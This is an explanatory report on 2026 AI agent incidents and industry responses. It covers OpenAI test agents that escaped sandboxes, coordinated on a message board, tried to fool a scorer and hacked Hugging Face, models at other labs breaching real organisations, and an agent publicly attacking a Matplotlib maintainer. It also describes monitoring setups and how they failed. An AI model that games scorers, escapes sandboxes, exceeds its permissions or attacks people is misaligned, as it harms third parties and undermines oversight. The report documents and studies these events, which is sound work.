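Large companies that adopt a standard can enforce parts of it without a law. OpenAI's *Authentication* guide says that ChatGPT does not support an MCP server unless the server's login service advertises PKCE, a protection that the MCP specification requires. PKCE protects against an attacker who intercepts the code that a login service sends back after the user approves access. The app generates a secret and first sends the login service only a scrambled version. To exchange the code for a token, the app must later send the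 original secret, which the attacker doesn't have.

A company that wants ChatGPT's users to reach its service therefore has to offer PKCE. This gives OpenAI some of a regulator's power, although it is easier to check that a service advertises a protection than that the protection works.

### What buyers can find out

Lemkin had never imagined that the test and live versions of the app shared a database. Suppliers publish little safety information that a more cautious buyer could have checked before choosing an agent. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) found that developers generally gave ample information about what their agents could do but only limited information about safety and risk management.

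The next edition, by Staufer and colleagues, examined 30 widely used agents and recorded evaluation and safety separately from technical capabilities. Most developers again shared little information about safety and evaluations. The two editions chose products differently and asked different questions, so they can't show precisely how disclosure changed. In both, buyers could still compare agents' abilities much more easily than their safeguards. Heavy spending on testing may therefore win a supplier few customers.

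Large companies can ask for more than individuals can. Under MCP's original arrangement, each employee had to connect each service separately, and might connect a personal account to a work tool by mistake. The company's security team had no central control and no single record of who had access to what. In *Enable enterprise IdP policy controls during MCP OAuth flows*, Parecki (June 2025) proposed that an administrator decide once which services each group of employees may use. Employees who log in would then get only those services.

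Parecki works for Okta, which sells the kind of login system the proposal relies on and became the first supported supplier. The customers complained partly about safety and partly about the nuisance of approving every connection, and a measure that saves employees time is easier to sell than one that only reduces risk. According to the Model Context Protocol blog, repeated requests for consent were among the biggest difficulties for businesses.

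By the summer of 2026 the extension was ready for general use. Anthropic had added it to Claude, and Microsoft had added it to its Visual Studio Code editor. The blog named seven services that supported it, including Asana, Canva and Figma. These are popular products, but few compared with the thousands of public MCP servers.

### Insurers and government standards

Insurers can influence suppliers of AI agents by deciding which losses to cover. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies. A business whose policy has such a clause must bear the loss itself or buy separate cover, so it has a reason to choose agents carefully, but the clause doesn't require any particular safeguard.

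The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, links insurance to an audit against its own standard for agents, AIUC-1. The audit helps buyers compare suppliers and provides the outside check that the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme lacked in its early years. But the standard is voluntary, so a supplier with weak safeguards can still sell to customers who don't ask for it.

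Government standards for agents are at an earlier stage. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology started an initiative that covers agents' security and identity and supports standards written by industry. It began months before that summer's break-ins, so they can't have prompted it. Such standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them, so their effect will depend largely on whether buyers write them into contracts.

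### An attack on someone who was not a customer

In February 2026 an AI agent submitted a change to Matplotlib, a free program for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, one of the volunteers who maintain it, rejected the change because the project required submissions of new code to involve a person who understood it. The agent then published a blog post that attacked Shambaugh by name and accused him of prejudice against AI.

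Shambaugh had not bought the agent, so had no subscription to cancel. It ran on OpenClaw, free software that people install and control themselves, so no supplier risked losing a paying customer, as Replit had. The agent later published an apology and its owner came forward anonymously, but neither step prevented other owners from running agents with the same freedom. Replit could separate the databases of all its customers, but nobody could make a similar change to every copy of OpenClaw.

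Reporting rules are also poorly suited to this kind of harm. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) note in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* that an incident meets California's main thresholds only if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys property worth over $1 billion. A breach that affected 10,000 people could fall below both. An attack on one volunteer's reputation and the deletion of one company's database fall far below them. Lemkin could at least complain to a chief executive who wanted to keep customers.

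## The AI agent break-ins disclosed in 2026 and the companies' new controls

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Like Scott Shambaugh, Hugging Face had not bought the agents that attacked it. OpenAI still paused some of its training, delayed a model and introduced expensive monitoring. Other AI companies searched their records and found break-ins from months earlier.

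### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. Each agent was supposed to attack a practice target from inside a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. OpenAI had left off some of the safeguards in its customers' versions to see what the models could do without them. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents found ways to reach the internet and leave each other messages, neither of which OpenAI had allowed. An unreleased research model did most of the damage, but some agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available, also took part.

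OpenAI invited outside investigators from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used an improvised message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received tasks that were unintentionally impossible, so they looked for a way to fool the automatic scorer. They believed it would check how they had obtained their answers, but OpenAI's version didn't, so the attack did not improve their scores.

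The agents ran their own code on 41 of the servers behind Hugging Face's live service and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also got into OpenAI's research systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool.

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July and suspected an AI agent. OpenAI's investigation began with a security alert three days later. OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026). OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

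### One disclosure leads to others

Anthropic began searching its own records on 23 July. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that OpenAI's announcement prompted the search, which covered 141,006 test runs. Staff stopped all cybersecurity tests on the first day, after seeing signs that models had reached the internet. By the next day they had found three incidents in which models had broken into real organisations.

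Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that provided the test environment. The models mostly assumed that the real systems they found were part of the exercise. In the most serious case, one reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data. One model eventually recognised that its target was real and stopped, but an older model recognised the same thing and carried on. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed anything, so they might never have known without the search.

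Meta disclosed on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company during tests by Irregular. An Irregular spokesperson linked this to the problem Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier (Ortutay, 2026, *A timeline of developments in AI safety*). Google's models had broken into three companies during tests by Irregular in May, but Google confirmed this only in September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about it.

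Three competing developers used the same contractor and had similar accidents. If one of them had noticed and reported the first accident, the others could have checked their own tests sooner.

Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced on 24 September that an OpenAI agent had got into a website for Medicare statistics in June. The site held only aggregate figures, and the government said the agent had not seen personal information. Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal the breach.

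The public learned of the break-ins in a different order from the one in which they happened:

| Developer and target | When it happened | When it became public |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, three organisations | From April | 30 July |
| Google, three companies | May | 18 September |
| OpenAI, Australian Medicare statistics site | 18 June | 24 September |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | July | 21 July |

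Anthropic later found a fourth case, from January, which its first search had missed. Staff came across it in August while collecting records for an outside review by METR, before the reviewers had read anything.

Outsiders had also begun looking for failures. In September the research group Transluce reported failed attempts to hack a US Education Department website, apparently by OpenAI's agents. It also reported attempts to hack a Canadian government site, but could not confidently attribute them to anyone.

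After OpenAI disclosed its problems first, other companies could admit to similar ones without being the only one in trouble, and could compare themselves favourably with OpenAI. Anthropic praised OpenAI for publishing its findings, but then listed several ways its own incidents differed. It called them closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (the models' tendency to behave as their developers intend).

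### What OpenAI changed and what it cost

Immediately after the break-in, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running in its research computing clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then checked each kind of work before letting it restart. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, also describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release. In this training, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had never before paused development over safety.

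OpenAI also extended its monitoring to all training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. Simple detectors monitor the model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI systems, which examine the agent's reasoning and actions. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

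An agent could therefore keep operating for about an hour even if everyone met both deadlines. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that much of the intrusion at Hugging Face took place within 13 hours, so an hour's delay would still have left time to stop most of it.

Monitoring the agents takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running them. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. Experts told Fortune that the computing used to investigate the break-in probably cost between $4 million and $15 million.

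Monitoring research agents uses chips that could otherwise serve customers, and computing power was already scarce. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that in September OpenAI temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan because customers were using so much of its capacity.

The model in such demand was GPT-6 Astra, which had not taken part in the break-in. From early August, OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development and release because the model might be unusually good at hacking. OpenAI announced on 18 August that its largest training run was on hold, then restarted the run on 28 August. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, gave the model the company's highest rating for hacking ability, "Critical", but judged the safeguards good enough for release. Customers had the model by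 11 September, although OpenAI at first limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. The company was still holding back some smaller experimental training runs.

The new controls soon failed. On 20 September an agent in training, which was supposed to use only a stored copy of the web, reached a public chatbot on the live internet. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its "safety case" had assumed this could not happen. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the kill switch failed too.

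OpenAI stopped the run and then paused all training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. It was the company's second pause in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. On 28 September OpenAI also shelved its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was much better at completing tasks, but its unauthorised behaviour worried the company's researchers.

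The September pause ended on 1 October. By November, when OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company was training its most advanced models without live internet access and could stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. It released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, the same month, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195*. By December OpenAI had resumed training and was selling a newer model than the one it had shelved, but it had also tightened its controls.

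### Controls that existed before July

OpenAI had already restricted an agent after failures that the public did not know about. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) came out on 20 July, the day before the company admitted its part in the break-in. It describes a model that could work alone for very long periods. OpenAI had given some of its staff access to the model.

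In one case, OpenAI staff told the model to post its results only to Slack, an internal messaging service, but the task instructions called for posting them publicly on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox and then posted the results on GitHub. OpenAI had tested the model before giving staff access, but those tests had not revealed this kind of behaviour.

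OpenAI suspended access, wrote new tests based on the failures, and trained the model to retain its instructions during long tasks. It also added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of an agent's actions, because each step can look harmless even when the result is harmful. The monitor can pause the agent and prompt the user to check. OpenAI restored limited access several weeks before it published the account. It made these changes before it reported the failures, so embarrassment in the press cannot explain them, and a failure that its own staff could see was enough to prompt them.

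OpenAI already had chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of trouble in the reasoning a model writes out as it works. The monitors covered many of its largest training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI later ran improved monitors on the records and concluded that they would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

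The August slowdown also had a basis in OpenAI's written policy. The company's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* required safeguards during development for any model that reached the Critical level, whether or not the company planned to release it. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* said the company could not rule out that Astra had reached that level. Even without the break-in, the framework would have required stronger safeguards for Astra.

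Some of the controls can still be traced to either the break-in or Astra. OpenAI had to monitor Astra more widely than other models because of Astra's hacking ability. But it also extended monitoring to tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had not rated Critical, more likely because of the break-in. OpenAI was inconsistent about the cause. It told reporters on 18 August that the safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", and eight days later wrote that it was strengthening them in response to both the break-in and Astra.

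The outside group METR had also warned about such behaviour. In May 2026 it documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Some agents had escaped from sandboxes or tried to hide what they had done. METR's report drew on confidential information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, so all four companies knew before the July break-in that an agent might escape from a test.

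### An outside investigation on OpenAI's terms

The three outside investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. The original plan was for two, but OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them more data after they pointed out gaps. They analysed about 1,300 records of agents' reasoning and actions, along with more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged, and they interviewed nine researchers. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

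Wijk and colleagues also found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, and that they already had a way to work out the answers. This corrected early reports, which had described the attack as an attempt to steal the test's answers.

OpenAI limited the investigators to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records they read were from 7 July or later. Their report runs to 91 pages, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), but it could not cover the warnings in May, the training that shaped the agents' behaviour, the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, or OpenAI's safeguards and response. Readers therefore have to rely on OpenAI's account of why staff did not stop the tests earlier.

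The investigators could not run the main model, which OpenAI had made off-limits even to its own researchers. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report, but the investigators said it had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it.

The three investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the break-in. These agents made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose records they were reading. The investigators did not catch the agents lying, but could not rule it out.

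According to The Decoder, METR had asked for more. It wanted investigators to be able to run every model involved, see complete records, interview staff and search the training data, and it expected a full investigation to take weeks or months. Anthropic was discussing terms closer to these, which would let METR see all the records and query the models.

Outside investigators who depend on companies to invite them have a reason to be tactful. Wijk and colleagues also acknowledge that they knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

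A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, the version of the report on the forum LessWrong, criticised OpenAI for setting restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted "NTSB-level access and editorial independence", required by law if companies would not grant them. The NTSB can investigate an airline without being invited or letting the airline choose which days it examines. An AI investigator could have the same access without becoming a regulator, as the NTSB does. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, wanted a law requiring companies to publish their agents' logs.

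### Did the failures produce the controls, or had haste delayed them?

The dates partly support the view that failures produced the controls. Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests two days after OpenAI's announcement, and OpenAI began monitoring one type of test only after such a test went wrong. Neither company had another obvious reason to act that week. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". One of the outside investigators agreed in a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, and added that this warning "might be the last one we get".

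But many of the missing precautions were ordinary ones. OpenAI received several warnings:

- In late May an internal team saw agents using the internet without permission and an agent using a message board.
- On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and the staff on duty decided that the test could continue.
- On 4 July the agents' activity crashed a shared service. The security team rebuilt it, and the tests resumed.

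The leaders who handled the July crash did not know about the message board that colleagues had seen in May. Delangue called closely tracking agents' logs "101 of agent monitoring". Anthropic accepted that checking internet connections before its tests, or watching the logs during them, would have helped reveal its own problem. Google's model got into one company by guessing passwords. In *Out of Bounds*, a commentary for the think tank CSIS, Mehta (2026) sees "deep flaws" in the leading AI companies' security practices.

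Such neglect doesn't prove that competition was to blame. OpenAI had a reason to save the computing power that monitoring would have used, and its rivals were releasing models quickly. But none of the companies' accounts describes a manager rejecting a safeguard to stay ahead of a rival. Anthropic's explanation is that tests with fictional targets had seemed low-risk. At OpenAI, people who saw early signs did not get the information to those who could act on it. A company with no competitors could have made the same mistakes.

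The early warnings were also ambiguous. OpenAI restricted its long-running model after staff saw it plainly disobey instructions, but in June the company let a test continue despite an alert that could have looked like a technical fault. Madsen and colleagues found that US airlines likewise learned from near misses only when the danger was obvious.

Competition may help explain which activities OpenAI chose to monitor. The company had monitored only the work it considered riskiest. After July it was willing to pay for much more monitoring, although nothing suggests that monitoring had become cheaper. OpenAI had learned that the danger was greater than it thought, and another break-in would have done far more damage to public trust in the company and caused it far more legal trouble.

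Ordinary security would not have solved everything, either, because the agents used previously unknown flaws in other companies' software. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded the wrong behaviour. For example, an agent that was supposed to recreate a program broke into the testing system, copied the original and received a high reward. A critical review, *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, argues that OpenAI is wrong to treat its problem as mostly ordinary.

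OpenAI changed its training to reward agents for recognising a broken task and stopping. It then used the hardest tasks from the July test to see whether models would attack systems that were off limits. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. These were OpenAI's own tests for a type of failure it already knew about. Four weeks after publishing the results, OpenAI shelved Astra's successor over unauthorised behaviour, so success with one model did not guarantee success with the next.

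OpenAI's August pause is the best evidence that a failure can outweigh competitive pressure, because its closest rival did not join in. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic thought its own safeguards made such a pause unnecessary. But OpenAI lost little time. The August pause lasted two weeks, the September one ended five days after OpenAI announced it, and Astra reached customers between the two pauses. A company might still refuse a pause long enough for a rival to overtake it.

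## AI companies' promises to pause or slow down

OpenAI paused its training only after its agents misbehaved. In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause before anything went wrong if its models became dangerous faster than it could make them safe. It gave up most of that promise in February 2026, about five months before the public heard of the Hugging Face break-in. Since the break-in, several chief executives have called for slower development, and Anthropic has postponed training its next model.

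### How a safety framework works

A safety framework is an AI company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards. Anthropic released its first, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, modeled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Level 2 covered current models at the time. A model would reach level 3 if it made catastrophic misuse substantially more likely than a search engine or textbook did, or if it showed early signs of being able to act on its own.

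Anthropic promised to test for these abilities during training, each time the effective computing power used to train a model had grown fourfold. If a model could guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon, for instance, Anthropic would need better defences against theft of the model and better filters against misuse. If those weren't ready, it had to stop training. PC Gamer quotes Anthropic as saying that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" when scaling outpaces the company's ability to follow its safety procedures.

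No major agent failure had happened by then, and the agents of 2023 could barely finish simple tasks, so Anthropic was preparing for a danger it expected. It also wanted other companies to be able to copy its approach. OpenAI published a framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published one in May 2024. At a summit in Seoul that same month, sixteen companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set. Governments organised the summit, so rivalry between companies was not the only influence.

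Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks competition for staff also helped spread responsible practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) recalls asking recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to mention it to the companies they had turned down. After a few did so, he says, those companies nearly always took more interest in the practice. The economic models of AI races leave out competition for staff. But the evidence for this effect is one chief executive's recollection, and a practice that attracts recruits may cost much less than a pause.

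The framework had its first large practical effect in May 2025. Anthropic could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, so it released the model with level 3 safeguards. Eight days earlier, it had narrowed the level 3 security standard so that the safeguards no longer had to stop certain insiders from stealing the model. The policy made Anthropic add protections it might otherwise have skipped, but Anthropic could rewrite a requirement just before it applied.

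### Exceptions for careless rivals

Over time, the companies gave themselves more freedom to respond to what their rivals did:

| Policy | When the company must hold back | What a rival's conduct can change |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | It pauses training if its safeguards aren't ready | It may loosen the rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state's reckless AI project |
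| Anthropic, October 2024 | It pauses training if it can't meet the required safeguards or find an adequate substitute | It "might decide to lower" its safeguards if a rival passes the same threshold without equivalent ones |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | It needs safeguards before releasing a model rated High, and while developing one rated Critical | It "may adjust" its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
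| Anthropic, February 2026 | It delays development if it believes it leads the field and the risk of catastrophe is significant | It makes no general promise to pause while rivals carry on |

In 2023, Anthropic said it would relax its rules only if a rival was close to causing a global catastrophe. A year later, it lowered the threshold to a rival posing a serious risk by being less careful than Anthropic. The company reasoned that if someone else had already created the danger, its own model would add little to it. In that case, it promised to acknowledge the risk publicly and press the US government to act.

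OpenAI's clause required it to confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment, judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the danger of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Google DeepMind had written two months earlier that its adoption of its own framework might depend on whether other developers adopted something similar.

Each company's reasoning makes sense on its own, but every company is also a rival to others. If OpenAI relaxed a safeguard because a careless start-up lacked it, Google could then cite both of them to justify doing the same. OpenAI's fourth condition would limit the damage, but the least careful developer would still help set everyone's standard. OpenAI has at least kept to its framework once when doing so was expensive, by strengthening its safeguards for Astra instead of invoking the clause.

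### Why Anthropic dropped its general promise

Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy set the safeguards needed at each level to keep risk acceptable, and committed Anthropic to pausing if it fell short. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, turned many of those safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic itself promised a roadmap of safety goals and regular risk reports, some of which outsiders would review.

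Firstpost reports that Anthropic blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. It also argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Without government help, a company might also be unable to achieve some of the security that the old policy would have required at higher levels.

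In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz calls it oversimplified but not wrong to say that competitive pressure made Anthropic scale back its commitments. Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders believe Anthropic broke its word, and that some now consider all such promises worthless. Critics also say that Anthropic employees had encouraged them to treat the policy as binding.

Competition alone doesn't explain why Anthropic dropped its pause promise in 2026, because it already had competitors when it made the promise in 2023. At that time, it hoped other companies and governments would adopt similar rules before its own became a serious burden. By 2026 its models were approaching the levels at which a pause might be necessary, and no law would have made its rivals pause too. The promise lasted 29 months, and Anthropic never announced a pause under it.

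This is the clearest example of competition eroding safety measures at an AI company, because the company itself named competition as a cause. Outsiders did gain risk reports, which give them more to examine than a promise does, but a company can publish an alarming report and carry on training. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) kept the same structure, including a separate appendix on competitors. It took effect on 8 July, eight days before Hugging Face announced the break-in.

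### Grades for AI companies

A public ranking might make companies compete on safety. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that organised a 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development, publishes one, the AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, it collected evidence on 35 indicators from public documents and a company questionnaire. Eight independent experts then graded each company in six areas, including its safety framework, its handling of current harms and its plans for preventing AI from threatening humanity's survival.

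| Company | Overall grade |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C |
| xAI, Z.ai, Meta, DeepSeek | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− |

No company got more than a D for preventing threats to humanity's survival. The grades are expert judgements, not measurements of how often a company's models cause harm, and a company that publishes more gives the panel more to reward. The panel graded the companies before Anthropic's February revision and the break-ins, so the grades don't reflect any change either made to the companies' ranking. Anthropic could weaken its pause promise and still rank first if its rivals promised even less.

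### Calls to slow down after the break-ins

In late July 2026, about a week after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). By September it had 1,386 signatures. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow AI development deliberately, including ways to check that everyone complied. They did not ask their employers to stop. They wrote that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

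The letter's signatories worried that companies might soon automate AI research, after which AI could improve faster than people could understand or control it. The letter did not mention the break-in, and the signatories would have had this reason to write even if OpenAI's agents had stayed in their sandbox.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) argues for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because of the attack on Hugging Face. The attack did little damage, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet. Amodei thinks every leading company should act as if the attack had been its own.

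People who hope for a warning shot expect responses like Amodei's. In February Anthropic had explained why it could not promise to pause alone, and less than seven months later its chief executive was arguing that the industry had to slow down. But a failure was only one of his two reasons. He had also complained before the break-in, in his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that political institutions were too slow for AI.

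Amodei proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed. Third, governments would seek an agreement that included China. Anthropic immediately committed itself to the first step and has since begun working with such evaluators, while the other two steps depend on rivals and governments.

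Grech (2026) recounts in *Dario Is Right* that within hours Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI also develops AI models, replied "Dario is right." Two days later President Trump, who had already objected that slowing down would help China, called the idea's premise a "sick conspiracy". Grech complains that neither Altman nor Musk had publicly defended the proposal against Trump by 17 September. Their support had so far required little of them, apart from Altman's promise about evaluators, which outsiders can check.

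### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text and other data. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) against theft and to improve the model's alignment. Amodei wrote that no actual or suspected safety or security incident had prompted the delay.

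That statement rules out a hidden accident at Anthropic as the cause of the delay. The Hugging Face attack may still have helped change what Anthropic considered safe enough, even though nothing new went wrong in November. Amodei had already used the attack to argue for higher standards, and the delay came from a decision to require a higher standard for the next generation of models.

Anthropic also adopted a waiting period as an experiment. For 14 days after it trains a model more capable than any before, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require every leading company to wait like this, starting at perhaps 60 to 90 days. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was also making a sacrifice by moving many researchers from improving capabilities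 to safety work.

The pause promised in 2023 had no fixed end, since Anthropic could resume only when its safeguards were ready. Anthropic chose the length of the new delay itself and expects it to end in January, but it has actually carried out this delay. Amodei hopes to make these steps formal over time but still rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable.

### How much time does a delay gain?

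The AI Futures Project, whose scenario Gan used, estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The estimate assumes that Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. Researchers can still improve their methods and run smaller experiments with existing models, so by the time pretraining starts, they have made most of the progress they would have made without the delay. Lifland thinks the true effect is slightly larger.

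Longer or broader restrictions would gain more time. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) applied the group's model to the arrival of superintelligence. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposed limiting the share of computing power that companies spend on making AI more capable.

| Restriction | What it would postpone | Estimated delay |
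|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days (Lifland) |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks (Lifland) |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days (Gould and Bostock) |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days (Gould and Bostock) |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months (Lifland) |
| 15% limit on computing for capabilities research | Very rapid, self-accelerating AI progress | About a year (Larsen and Dean) |

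The estimates for waiting periods assume that companies observe the wait the whole time AI is speeding up its own development. For the 60- to 90-day wait, Lifland also assumed that it would start in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement in a model, which is generous. Lifland calls those results very uncertain. All the estimates come from one group or from others using its model, and that group wants AI research to pause as soon as possible, so agreement among the estimates is not independent confirmation.

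Amodei thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. By these estimates, none of Anthropic's own measures comes close to gaining that much time. The mathematician Olle Häggström first compared Amodei's September proposal to slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) decided that 85 rather than 50 would have been a fairer figure.

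The forecast doesn't measure whether the delay served the purpose Anthropic gave for it. A security team still gets six more weeks to protect a model, even if dangerous AI arrives only two days later. The forecast does suggest that the delay barely weakened Anthropic's research position, whereas Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both could be right, since Anthropic might lose customers to a rival that releases a better model first, even if its research slows very little.

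### Antitrust law

In Gan's model, a company that slows down alone makes the race only modestly safer, which gives companies a reason to slow down together. But American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, because companies that agree not to improve their products may leave customers with worse ones.

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's first essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They accuse the companies of illegally agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). They want a court order to stop the alleged agreement and three times their losses in damages.

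The plaintiffs' complaint relies almost entirely on public statements. Amodei had written that some safety discussions would need a narrow exemption from antitrust law. Altman then said that OpenAI would not wait for one, and a colleague confirmed that OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs treat these statements as an offer, an acceptance and proof that the companies knew the risk. They do not allege that the companies' safety concerns are fake.

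A bill in Congress would relax the law, but mainly for a different purpose. Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) on 23 July. Schiff's office, in *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), presents it as a way for AI companies to share information about security threats, especially distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. Banks's office emphasised Chinese espionage. Companies that shared information would have a defence in court if they could prove they had acted in good faith and only for security.

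The defence would not cover price-fixing or dividing up a market. An agreement to delay better models looks more like those practices than like a warning about a hacker, so the bill probably would not protect it. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that senators also tried to put a narrow exemption into the annual defence bill. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the AI companies approached Congress and regulators about a much broader exemption for a coordinated slowdown, and the administration accused them of trying to keep out competitors.

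Antitrust law can obstruct even modest cooperation. Companies can ask the government whether a plan is legal, but Just Security points out that an answer often takes months, which is too slow in an emergency. Six large companies share some safety information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, but SpaceXAI and smaller developers are not members.

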